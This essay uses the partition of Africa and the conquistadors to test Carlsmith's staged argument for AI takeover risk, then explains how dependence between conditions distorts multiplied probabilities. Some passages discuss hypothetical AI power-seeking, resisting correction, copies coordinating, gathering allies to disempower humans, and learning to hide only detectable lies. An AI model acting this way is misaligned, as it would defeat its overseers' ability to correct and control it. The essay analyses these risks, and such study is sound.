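The feasibility row is the easiest to defend. Steamships and quinine let European governments send armed men inland at a price they could afford, and Carlsmith's first premise is also about what people can build and afford. But feasibility covers only part of what historians mean by "means". In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick separates power over nature, which technology gives its owners, from power over other people, which he thinks often doesn't last. An AI system that outperforms the best human engineers has something like power over nature. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers whether it could turn this into lasting control over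 people, so his argument splits "means" between two stages.

The motives in the second premise are those of the funders. Leopold II had his own reasons for sending Stanley up the Congo, as AI companies do for building agents. These reasons need not include wanting the agent to take over. Carlsmith imagines scientists who create chimpanzees cleverer than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and military strategies. Even people who suspected that the chimpanzees would seize power if they could would find it hard to refuse their help, because a politician who refused might lose to a rival who accepted. European ministers who saw little value in the African interior similarly worried about leaving it to a competitor.

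Carlsmith's third premise, which is about AI systems with the wrong aims, covers means and opportunity as well as motive. It concerns whether a system would seek power in the situations it actually meets, and Carlsmith discusses three things that developers could control to prevent this: the system's objectives (motive), its capabilities (means) and its circumstances (opportunity). A developer might train a system to care only about short-term results, or build one that is brilliant at cancer research but can't hack or persuade. Another might keep the system off the internet and make sure that it would get caught if it misbehaved. A probability for this premise is therefore already a judgement about all three causes. Motive is easier to match in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which separates it from the other causes by listing misalignment and power-seeking as different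 claims.

For the fourth premise to hold, a system must have an aim that power would serve and be in a situation where seeking power is worthwhile. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The system is misaligned and does harm, but it isn't trying to gain anything or to stop people from fixing it. He also points out that for most people it makes little sense to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They want the money equally in both cases, but the second opportunity is much better.

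Whether AI systems succeed at the fifth premise depends on their opposition as well as their own ability, much as the Europeans' military advantage depended on what weapons African armies had. Carlsmith expects future defenders to have better ways of detecting and resisting dangerous AI systems, some of them using AI. His premise doesn't require one AI system to rule the world. Many systems could compete with one another and still leave humans without power, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person rules the planet. The partition of Africa resembles this more closely than conquest by a single empire would, because the European powers divided the continent as rivals and nearly every African state still lost its independence.

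The last premise is a judgment about the outcome, so it has no counterpart among the causes. A historian can explain how Leopold acquired the Congo without deciding how much harm his rule did. Carlsmith leaves open whether humanity should one day share power with AI systems, but he wants people to make that decision knowingly, without AI systems forcing it on them.

### A conqueror trained by the people it might conquer

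The comparison is weakest on where the motive comes from. French ministers, merchants and officers formed their ambitions before the French reached the Niger, without any influence from the people they would conquer. An AI system acquires its aims in training, which is run by people who don't want it to take over.

Developers who measure exactly what they want in training may still end up with a system that pursues a goal they did not intend. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system could learn to look for green arrows instead. It would do perfectly well in training and go wrong only in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else. *A Review of the Evidence* calls this goal misgeneralisation.

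Liking green arrows is very different from wanting to rule, and Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence to connect the two. He treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The agents got no reward for touching the movable blocks and ramps, but they learned to take control of them because doing so helped them win. This is modest evidence, because the environment was simple, it is unclear how much the agents planned, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

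A forecaster therefore can't use the partition to estimate how often training will produce dangerous aims. The comparison may even make the risk look too high, because AI developers can try to choose which systems they face, examine their intentions and retrain them, while African rulers could do none of this with European officers. But such attempts can backfire. Carlsmith warns that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

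### Agents who exceeded their instructions

The partition does include agents whose aims differed from their governments'. Carl Peters, a German colonial enthusiast, collected treaties from chiefs on the East African mainland in late 1884, although the German government had warned him to expect no protection. He took them to Berlin, and in February 1885, the day after the Berlin Conference closed, Bismarck's government gave his society an imperial charter. In 1890 Peters marched to Buganda without official support and signed a treaty with its king. He gained nothing from it, because Germany gave up its claims there in an agreement with Britain that July.

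French officers in the Western Sudan, the savannah between Senegal and the Niger, had less excuse than Peters because they were serving soldiers. Lieutenant-Colonel Étienne Bonnier led a column to Timbuktu in January 1894 against the orders of the colony's civilian governor. Tuareg fighters killed him within days, but France kept the town.

Like a misaligned AI system, Peters and Bonnier could be useful to their superiors, who were too far away to supervise them closely, and both took more than anyone had authorised. It is less clear that their governments minded. A government that charters the company or keeps the town has arguably got something it wanted, even if it would not have ordered it. Carlsmith has a similar difficulty in defining "unintended" behaviour. He counts power-seeking as unintended even if developers think it will probably happen and deploy the system anyway, but admits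 that this isn't a particularly principled way to draw the line.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Africans suffered most from the officers' disobedience, while the government that had failed to control them often gained land. An AI takeover would harm the developers too, so they have a stronger reason to prevent one than Bismarck had to restrain Peters. How much stronger is uncertain, because much of the harm would be to other people, and Carlsmith doubts that every developer would take that into account.

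Another French expedition came closer to an attempted takeover. In 1899 Captains Paul Voulet and Julien Chanoine were leading a column from the Niger towards Lake Chad when reports of their massacres reached Paris. The government sent Lieutenant-Colonel Jean-François Klobb after them to take command. Voulet had his men shoot Klobb dead, and told his officers he would found an empire of his own. Within days his African soldiers mutinied and killed both captains.

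Voulet resisted correction, as a power-seeking AI system might, and turned against the government that had sent him. He failed because he depended on soldiers who did not share his ambition. An AI system might not have this weakness. Carlsmith suggests that copies of the same system could coordinate much more effectively than groups of humans.

### When a means is also an opportunity

Even where an AI stage has a good historical counterpart, whether it belongs under means, motive or opportunity can depend on how someone describes the facts. Quinine, for example, helped more Europeans survive in Africa. Headrick counts it among the key technologies of the nineteenth-century conquests, which makes it a means. But he also describes African disease as an environmental obstacle. Because malaria was a circumstance external to the conquerors, a historian could equally say that quinine created an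 opportunity by removing that obstacle.

Infections that the Spanish brought to the Americas helped their invasion by killing enormous numbers of people. The Spanish had not planned this, so disease looks like an opportunity in this case. If an AI system designed a virus and released it deliberately, disease would be a means.

Carlsmith gives an example in which the boundary moves for another reason. He hires a contractor called Bob and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, so Bob has no opportunity to steal from it. If Bob were a better hacker, he might have one, even though the account was the same. His skill would be a means that also created the opportunity. For the same reason, nobody can list the opportunities an AI system will have without first deciding how capable it is.

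### The conquistadors as precedents

In his short 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo drew on conquests from more than three centuries before the partition. He was arguing against the idea that an AI system starting out in a laboratory, with hardly any money, would need a god-like advantage that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined in order to take over. He gave three counterexamples. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca Empire in about 1530.

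Kokotajlo thinks technology helped the Spaniards win, but that their lead was far from god-like. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. A questioner suggested that armour Aztec weapons couldn't pierce was a god-like power in its own way. Kokotajlo agreed that the armour mattered, but replied that many Spaniards had swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Many Spaniards died in battle, and the expedition was nearly destroyed several times.

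He describes takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A conqueror offers a better *Schelling point* than his rivals, meaning an obvious choice for people who want to be on the same side as everyone else. The conqueror doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings him allies for the next battle. According to the discussion after the talk, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

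One commenter added that if each conquest makes the next one easier, then once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the empire's final size may depend less on that advantage than on how much there is to conquer. Another pointed out that large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol Empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. AI systems might not face the same limit, since slow communication was one reason large empires were hard to hold together.

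Critics of Kokotajlo's argument say that disease, above all smallpox, was the main cause of Spain's victories in the Americas. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro's conquest, and a civil war followed. The critics also point to Africa, where disease hindered the invaders. Headrick agrees about Africa, and thinks disease best explains why Portugal failed to do there what Spain did in the Americas. For the Americas, he emphasises horses and steel weapons as well as disease.

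Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the indigenous Americans' strength by 90 percent, a small force with a modest advantage would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. One critic answered that Afonso had mostly taken ports, and that a society losing nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading several histories.

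The 90 percent calculation is not a convincing reply, because it assumes that strength falls in proportion to population, which the critic denied. The order of events in Mexico is better evidence for Kokotajlo, because Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor prisoner and allied with the Tlaxcalans, the Aztecs' enemies, before smallpox arrived. In Peru, however, the epidemic came before the conquest.

The argument is mainly relevant to the fifth premise, disempowerment. If a small force with a moderate lead can gather allies along the way, an AI system could need much less of an advantage to take over than people usually assume. This fits with Kokotajlo's estimate of 95 percent for that premise, compared with Carlsmith's 40 percent. If the critics are right about disease, disempowerment depends more on whether the world is already in disarray.

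Neither side's case helps us assess alignment or whether an AI system would seek power. Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superior and defeated the force sent to arrest him, so he is another agent who exceeded his instructions. But nobody had trained him to want something else, and he was ambitious before he landed in Mexico.

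## How dependence changes a multiplied probability

Carlsmith's multiplication follows the *chain rule*, which for three conditions is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule always holds, whether the conditions cause one another, share a cause or are unrelated. It also works in any order, so a historian could start with the motive for conquest and then ask how likely the means were, given that motive.

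People often judge each condition on its own and use a simpler product, P(A) × P(B) × P(C). As with the ferry and the restaurant, the result can be badly wrong even when all the separate probabilities are right.

### Three conditions with one cause

Suppose a forecaster in 1870 gives means, motive and opportunity a probability of 0.3 each. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 1 in 37.

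Now suppose that all three depend on how fast European industry grows. Fast growth has a probability of 0.25, and each condition then has a probability of 0.9. With slow growth, each has a probability of only 0.1. Once the pace of growth is fixed, the conditions are independent. Taken alone, each condition is exactly as likely as the forecaster thought:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

But the probability that all three hold is now

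0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.183

which is almost seven times the forecaster's answer. It is easier to see why by following 4,000 imaginary histories.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Total | Share of the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | |
| Means | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.30 |
| Means and motive | 810 | 30 | 840 | 0.70 |
| All three | 729 | 3 | 732 | 0.871 |

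The chain rule uses the values in the last column: 0.3 × 0.70 × 0.871 = 0.183. If the conditions were independent, only 108 of the 4,000 histories would have had all three.

The values rise because each condition that holds is evidence of fast growth. Growth is fast in 25 percent of all the histories, 75 percent of those with the means, and 96 percent of those with both means and motive. A forecaster who keeps using 0.3 at every step ignores this evidence.

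In this example, the conditions tend to hold at the same time only because they have a common cause. None of them causes another, so steamships don't create the desire for a colony or vice versa. If the conditions also encouraged one another, the later values could be higher still.

Engineers have the same problem when they estimate how likely a machine is to fail. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), describes *common-cause failures*, in which a fire, a flood or vibration disables several components at once. A backup pump is little use if the same fire destroys both pumps. The risk that the whole system fails can then depend mainly on the risk of a fire. The imaginary histories are similar, since growth was fast in 729 of the 732 that had all three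 conditions. Ferson and colleagues also complain that many risk analysts think they can safely ignore dependence, and that even those who know better sometimes leave it out because they have no data on it.

A common cause also changes the effect of adding conditions. Cioffi-Revilla (2022), in *Nabladot Analysis of Hybrid Theories in International Relations*, treats every international event as a conjunction of necessary conditions. Stable peace between two countries, for instance, requires that neither threatens the other's most important interests, that both prefer negotiating to fighting, and that their negotiations can succeed. He notes that if the conditions are not independent, the conditional probabilities "still multiply". To study how the number of conditions matters, he gives each the same probability *P*, so an event with *N* conditions has a probability of *P* to the power *N*.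 Ten conditions at 0.9 each would give 0.35.

Multiplying a long list of conditions in that formula can quickly shrink a probability, but the values being multiplied may rise along the way. Suppose the imaginary histories had a fourth condition with the same probabilities as the other three. If all four were independent, the total would fall from 0.027 to 0.008. With growth as a common cause, it would fall only from 0.183 to 0.164, because a history that already has means, motive and opportunity will nearly always have the fourth condition too. The number of stages in an argument is therefore a poor guide to how unlikely its conclusion is.

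### The limits of dependence

If three conditions each have a probability of 0.3, the probability that all three hold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, depending on how the conditions are related. It is 0 if they never all occur together. It is 0.3 if they always occur together, and it can't be higher, because all three can't hold more often than any one of them does. Simple multiplication gives 0.027, which is near the bottom of that range.

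The probability that several conditions all hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. If the means for conquest had a probability of 0.05 in 1870, no connection with motive or opportunity could have raised the probability of conquest above 0.05. The lower limit is the sum of the conditions' probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of conditions, or zero if that result is negative. Ferson and colleagues trace limits of this kind to the mathematicians George Boole (1854) and Maurice Fréchet (1935).

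The range of possible joint probabilities is much narrower if the conditions are likely. If three conditions each have a probability of 0.9, each fails with a probability of only 0.1, so the probability that all three hold is at least 0.7. It can be as high as 0.9, and multiplying the three gives 0.729. Ignoring dependence can cause the largest proportional errors when the separate probabilities are low.

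Dependence can also make a joint probability lower than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. Suppose raiders approach a town on half of all nights, and the town's gate is unguarded on half of all nights. If the two were unrelated, the raiders would find the gate unguarded on 25 percent of nights. But suppose the townspeople can see the raiders' campfires, and leave the gate unguarded on 20 percent of the nights when raiders are near and 80 percent of the other nights. The gate is still unguarded on half of all nights, but raiders find it unguarded on only 10 percent of all nights (0.5 × 0.2). This is negative dependence, because the gate is less likely to be unguarded when raiders are near.

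A staged estimate may involve both positive and negative dependence. A cause that makes two stages more likely to happen together might also frighten people into blocking a third. Nobody can tell from the separate probabilities alone whether their product is too high or too low.

### When the stage values are uncertain

In the imaginary histories, the forecaster knew every probability and was unsure only about how fast industry would grow. In practice, a forecaster is often unsure about the probabilities themselves, and the same view of the world may make them all high or all low.

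In an invented estimate with six stages, a forecaster thinks two worldviews are equally likely to be right. If the pessimistic one is right, every stage has a probability of 0.8, and if the optimistic one is right, every stage has a probability of 0.2. The average for each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6 percent. But the forecaster believes there is a 50 percent chance of a 26 percent risk (0.8⁶) and a 50 percent chance of almost no risk (0.2⁶). The overall risk is therefore 13 percent, about eight times the figure from multiplying the averages.

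For two uncertain values, *X* and *Y*, the general rule is

average of (*X* × *Y*) = average of *X* × average of *Y* + covariance of *X* and *Y*

The *covariance* is positive if the two values tend to be high or low together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are unrelated. With only two of the six stages, the average product is 0.34, which is the product of the averages (0.25) plus the covariance (0.09). If the forecaster's doubts about each stage were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right answer, however large the doubts were.

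A forecaster who conditions carefully gets this right automatically. If the first stage comes true, the pessimistic worldview becomes 80 percent likely, so the forecaster should put the second stage at 0.68, not 0.5, which gives a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The worldview affects this calculation in the same way industrial growth affected the imaginary histories, even though it is a belief about the world rather than an event in it.

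Analysts of nuclear reactors call this *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has guidance on how to handle it. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a reactor has two valves of the same design, and that the chance of such a valve sticking is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. The true figure is the same for both valves, so the chance that both stick is about 0.5 percent, the average of 0.01 percent and 1 percent. Squaring the average chance of 5.5 percent would give only 0.3 percent. Deng (2018) observes that putting the average of each input into a reactor model gives roughly the right overall average only when the analyst leaves this correlation out.

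### Bates's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates tried to account for uncertainty in the stage values and estimated that if artificial general intelligence is invented, the risk of a catastrophe in which it escapes human control is about 1.6 percent. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making fund whose own central estimate was 15 percent.

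The method comes from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The paradox is that the universe seems to offer many chances for intelligent life to arise, yet we see no sign of any. In their simplest example, nine factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion. Even at those odds, a galaxy has so many stars that finding it empty would be very surprising. They then let each factor fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average product is still one in a billion, but several factors may now be tiny at once, so an empty galaxy is no longer surprising.

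Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises into six questions, assuming that AGI is invented, setting no deadline, and adding a step to exclude catastrophes that someone had deliberately told the AI system to cause. Multiplying the typical answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of these simulations and 50 percent or more in around 5 percent of them.

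Bates explains that low values lower a product more than high values can raise it. Four stages at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1 percent, and adding a sixth stage at 100 percent leaves that result unchanged. Most of the survey questions received some very low answers, so many of the simulated worlds included at least one.

This explains why the typical simulated world is fairly safe, but the figure of 1.6 percent also depends on how Bates averaged the worlds. Bates took the *geometric mean* of the odds (a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4) and converted the result back into a probability. A geometric mean multiplies n values together and takes the nth root, so the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, while their ordinary average is 50.5. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 worlds was 9.65 percent.

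Readers of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the geometric mean. One, who worked at the foundation behind the Future Fund, imagined a bet equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of winning. The overall chance is 25 percent, so it makes sense to risk $20 to win $80. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent, so someone relying on it would turn down a good bet. Another reader noticed that 7.6 percent of Bates's worlds had a risk above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk, so the total can't be as low as 1.6 percent if we take the simulation at face value.

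Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue, because any single figure hides the difference between safe and dangerous worlds. Suppose some houses in a neighbourhood have a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year because a bad electrician wired them, and the others have a 1 percent chance. Finding out who wired your house would be better than insuring it as if its risk were average. This is a good argument for learning more before acting, but it doesn't make 1.6 percent the right probability for someone who has to bet before finding out.

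In the same exchange, a commenter predicted that multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to the six questions would give about the same result as the ordinary average of all the simulated worlds. Bates tried it and got 9.74 percent, against 9.65 percent from the simulation. The two agree because the computer drew each answer separately, which made the stage values independent. So even the 9.65 percent figure depends on the assumption that someone's view of one stage is unrelated to their view of the next.

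Bates called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If the first AGI turned out to be a simulated human brain, for example, it might already have human values, which would make alignment easy. The difficulty of alignment would then depend on how AGI was invented, so it would be a mistake to draw the two independently. Bates tried some fixes and thought the objection wasn't fatal, but left the problem to a better statistician.

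The survey answers showed signs of correlation. By Bates's count, ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10 percent: five gave one, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, for a total of 19 low answers. If these had been scattered at random, about 13 people would have given exactly one, and probably nobody would have given three or more. The low answers were concentrated among a few optimists, but the simulation combined them with answers from more worried respondents. Bates saw this as some evidence of correlation, but not enough to overturn the conclusion.

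Keeping each person's six answers together raised the geometric figure from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Bates suspected that missing answers explained the difference, but correlation would also raise the figure. The low answers had a larger effect. When Bates dropped the lowest tenth of the estimates, the figure rose to about 7 percent.

### More than one way to meet a condition

So far, each condition has had a single probability, with no account of how it might come about. Cioffi-Revilla and Starr (1995), in *Opportunity, Willingness and Political Uncertainty*, proposed a theory of political behaviour that provides one. They argue that the opportunity to act and the willingness to do so are both necessary conditions for political action, such as going to war or joining a coalition. Their "operational opportunity" includes means as well as opportunity in the historians' sense, because an actor without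 the means has no practical opportunity. Each condition can come about in several ways that can substitute for one another, none of which is certain to occur.

The theory therefore combines conjunction and disjunction. A government needs both opportunity and willingness, but it may be willing because it wants markets, fears a rival or needs to win an election. If there are *k* independent ways to meet a condition, each with probability *p*, the condition fails only if all of them fail. Its probability is

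1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table uses an invented value of 0.3 for every way of meeting a condition, and assumes that opportunity and willingness are independent.

| Ways to meet each condition | Probability of one condition | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

When each condition can be met in three ways, the probability of acting is nearly five times what it is when each can be met in only one. Both conditions are still necessary, and no single way of meeting them has become more likely. A forecaster who gives willingness a probability of 0.3 after considering only markets has therefore estimated the probability of only one of the motives that could produce it.

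An alternative route can also bypass a condition. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third one does. Suppose the three conditions are independent, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two both hold with a probability of 0.09, but the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.18, which is about twice as high as it would be without the third condition. Carlsmith made this kind of correction when he added a percentage point or two for cases outside his premises.

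Alternative ways of meeting a condition may also be dependent. Positive dependence makes several conditions more likely to hold together, but it makes at least one of several alternatives less likely to be available, because the alternatives tend to be missing together. If willingness can come about in three ways, each with a probability of 0.9 if industry grows fast and 0.1 if it doesn't, like the conditions in the imaginary histories, the chance of at least one is 0.453. It would be 0.657 if the three were independent.

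If opportunity also has three such ways, and all six depend on the same growth, the probability of having both conditions is 0.30. That is well below the 0.43 in the table, because the common cause makes each condition less likely. It is still higher than the 0.21 from multiplying 0.453 by itself, because the common cause also makes the two conditions tend to hold together.

The depression that began in 1873 made European exporters want new markets. It also spread protectionism, which made ministers fear being shut out. Treating these motives as independent would overstate the chance that at least one of them would arise, so the number of motives on a historian's list doesn't show how likely Europeans were to want African territory.

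## How means, motives and opportunities produced one another in Africa

In the imaginary histories, means, motive and opportunity tended to occur together only because industrial growth contributed to all three. In the real partition, they also helped cause one another. A forecaster who only wants to multiply probabilities doesn't need to distinguish these cases, because causation and a shared cause both raise a conditional probability. The direction of causation doesn't matter either. If Europeans with the means were more likely to have a motive, then Europeans with a motive were more likely to have the means, because both mean that the two conditions occurred together more often than they would if they were independent.

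When two developments merely fall in the same decade, learning about one gives no reason to revise the probability of the other. Anyone who wants to prevent a conquest needs to know whether one development caused the other or both had a shared cause. Taking away the steamships would have weakened the motive only if the steamships were helping to create it.

### When better tools made conquest more attractive

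Headrick counts a technological lead as a motive in its own right. In *Imperialism and Technology*, he adds that the temptation to use that lead is greatest when a weaker society disappoints a stronger one, for instance by following another religion, mistreating its own people or withholding valuable resources. The stronger society may have had such complaints long before it had gunboats, but gunboats make them easy to act on.

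The historian Michael Adas also connected tools to motives in *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989). As Headrick summarises him, Europeans took their technical superiority as proof that they were also superior in religion, culture and even biology. Someone who believes this can easily come to see conquest as a right.

However, European failure in Africa also encouraged racist beliefs. In *The White Man's Grave*, Curtin (1961) describes a dispute among European naturalists about whether all humans were one species. Those who believed in separately created races pointed out that Europeans in the tropics died of fevers that seemed to spare Africans. This was mainly because Africans who survived malaria as small children kept a good deal of resistance to it, though very many infants died. Curtin finds that by about 1850, the deadliness of the African climate for white people had become central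 to pseudo-scientific racism. If both failure and success in Africa could encourage racism, then we can infer less about Europeans' beliefs from their good steamships than Adas's argument alone would suggest.

British policy in West Africa gives better evidence that means affected motives. Three governors of Sierra Leone died in successive years from 1826 to 1828. In 1830, mainly for medical reasons, the government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as possible and eventually replace them with men of African descent. It never fully carried this out, partly because the navy needed a base for its patrols against the slave trade. In the 1840s the death rate fell sharply, and Curtin connects the fall with a new optimism among missionaries and officials. More missionaries went into Yoruba country, and Britain made treaties along the coast, captured Lagos in 1851 and made it a colony in 1861.

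British ministers had wanted to stop the slave trade and increase commerce long before the death rate fell, so better medicine probably didn't give them a new desire. Curtin calls the medical reforms a permissive factor in the later scramble and denies that they caused it directly. But governments are less likely to act on a wish when doing so takes more lives and money. Medicine did little to create the motive if "motive" means only the wish, but it probably did a lot if the word means being willing to accept the deaths and expense. The second meaning is more useful in a staged estimate, since a government that wants a colony won't get one unless it is willing to staff it. In that sense the means did raise the probability of the motive, although another three decades passed before the partition.

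### How the Niger became survivable

Europeans learned to survive in West Africa largely because some of them were determined to work there. A private steamer expedition to the Niger in 1832–34 lost 83 percent of its European staff. The British government nevertheless sent another in 1841, after a campaign by the politician Thomas Fowell Buxton. He wanted to end the slave trade by encouraging Africans to grow and sell tropical crops instead. *Science on the Niger* (Gillin 2018) describes a petition with more than 1.5 million signatures and a public meeting of over 5,000 people in London. Lord John Russell, the colonial secretary, also worried that the French, the Portuguese or the Texans would seize the river for their own slave trades. He asked the expedition's officers to buy land if they could and gave them draft treaties for African rulers to sign.

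The navy had no suitable ships, so the government paid for three new iron steamers. Doctors believed that bad air from rotting vegetation caused fever, so David Boswell Reid, a chemist who had ventilated the House of Commons, designed a system to filter the ships' air. On each ship, a steam-driven fan could push air through an iron chest full of chemically treated cloths and then along tubes to the cabins. Reid kept the pressure inside higher than outside so that no river air could leak in.

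None of this stopped mosquitoes, and fever broke out within a month. By early September more than 70 of the 302 crew were ill, and 27 people had died by 20 September. Curtin puts the final loss at 35 percent of the Europeans who went. Buxton's supporters reported that only a sixth of the crew had died, a figure that presumably included the African sailors. A new government, less interested in humanitarian ventures, ordered the expedition home. According to *Medical History of the 1841 Niger expedition*, one of the ships went back up the river in July 1842 with only eight white men on board. Seven caught fever, and two died of its after-effects.

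Gillin uses the expedition to criticise Headrick for studying only the technologies that succeeded, and for writing as though conquest follows once people have an economic motive and the tools. Reid's ventilators protected nobody, but they made ministers confident that Britain could intervene on the Niger. A government can therefore act on means that it only thinks it has. Anyone who assigns a probability to "means" has to decide whether it covers the belief that affects the decision to intervene or the actual capability that determines what happens afterwards.

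The expedition did help produce a means that worked. Its surgeons had orders to give the men cinchona bark, or quinine extracted from it, at their discretion. One surgeon, T. R. H. Thomson, kept testing the treatment after the ships left the river and concluded that the usual doses had been too small and too irregular. He took quinine himself and had no fever in Africa, then stopped taking it in England and came down with malaria. He published his results in 1846. The next year Alexander Bryson, another naval doctor, showed that regular use was associated with less illness and fewer deaths. The navy adopted quinine as its usual protection against malaria, and at the end of 1848 the army's medical department recommended it to the governors in West Africa.

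In 1854 William Baikie took the steamer *Pleiad* up the Niger and the Benue, further than any European had gone before, and came back to the coast without losing anyone.

| Europeans in West Africa | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Private Niger expedition | 1832–34 | 83 percent |
| Government Niger expedition | 1841–42 | 35 percent |
| Baikie's Niger expedition | 1854 | none |
| Navy's African squadron | 1825–45 | 65 per 1,000 a year |
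| Navy's African squadron | 1846–48 | 27 per 1,000 a year |
| Navy's African squadron | 1858–67 | 27 per 1,000 a year |
| Enlisted soldiers on shore | 1819–36 | 483 per 1,000 a year |
| Army officers on shore | 1819–36 | 209 per 1,000 a year |
| Officials on the Gold Coast | 1881–97 | 76 per 1,000 a year |
| Officials in Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 per 1,000 a year |

These are Curtin's figures. Baikie's result impressed the public most, but only 12 of the 66 people on the *Pleiad* were European. If each of the twelve had run a 35 percent risk of dying, as in 1841, the chance that all of them would survive would have been about 0.6 percent. With a 10 percent risk, it would have been 28 percent. The voyage is therefore good evidence that the danger had fallen, but it gives little evidence of how much. The calculation also treats the twelve risks as independent, although the Europeans shared a river,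 a season and a doctor. Baikie at first gave more credit to his choice of season than to quinine.

Quinine also accounted for only part of the improvement. The squadron's death rate had fallen to 27 per 1,000 by 1846–48, when the navy was only beginning to change its orders. By then, doctors on the coast had largely stopped taking 20 to 50 ounces of blood from patients at the start of a fever, and they were starting to give up huge doses of mercury. The navy had also learned to keep its ships at least a mile from shore.

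The Niger expedition and the patrols against the slave trade supplied surgeons who saw fever every year and had reason to test remedies. This appears to have led to the method of using quinine. Buxton's campaign was not responsible for the drug itself, because chemists isolated quinine in 1820 and British manufacturers were producing it by 1827.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a link would affect an estimate. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that Europeans would strongly want to enter the interior. Suppose also that their chance of learning to control malaria by 1854 was 50 percent if they did and 20 percent if they did not. The overall chance of controlling malaria was then 32 percent, with 20 percentage points coming from the case in which they strongly wanted to enter. Someone who knew only that Europeans could now survive on the Niger should therefore raise the probability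 that they strongly wanted to enter from 40 to about 63 percent.

The real increase was probably smaller if the wish in question is governments' desire for territory in the 1880s. Buxton wanted to end the slave trade, but later conquerors used the medicine for other purposes. The two aims overlapped somewhat, since one of his allies, the lawyer George Stephen, openly expected colonisation to follow wherever Britain founded settlements.

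### Industry and rivalry as common causes

Headrick also traces both means and motives to industrialisation. It gave Western countries a "ravenous appetite" for raw materials and for stimulants from overseas, as well as the steamboats, rifles, telegraphs and quinine with which they could impose their will. The depression then added a reason to worry about markets. Sanderson notes that it followed about 25 years of unusually fast growth, and that some industrial economies had an especially severe recession between 1878 and 1884, just as the partition began.

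However, Europeans wanted and won empires before they industrialized. Hoffman points out that in 1800, when Europeans already controlled large parts of the world, the Industrial Revolution had barely started in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. Very little of the territory they controlled was in tropical Africa, where the Portuguese had failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola and disease kept most Europeans out until the nineteenth century. So industry could still have been a common cause in Africa even though it was not one in Mexico.

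Industrial demand for raw materials gave Europeans an interest in Africa, but it took something more, such as fear of another country's tariffs, to turn that interest into a reason for annexation. A manufacturer who needs palm oil can buy it without governing the people who make it, and for most of the nineteenth century British policy in Africa was to trade without ruling.

Headrick's other common cause is competition, which he calls the engine of both technological innovation and imperialism. Hoffman's *tournament model* explains how competition could produce weapons. It begins with the people who decided on European wars between about 1500 and 1800, mostly kings and princes. Victory brought them glory and defeat did them little personal harm, while their subjects paid the taxes and died in the fighting. Excluding civil wars, no major western European monarch lost the throne because of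 a defeat between 1498 and 1789. Rulers also struggled to settle disputes by bargaining, because glory could not be shared and came only from war.

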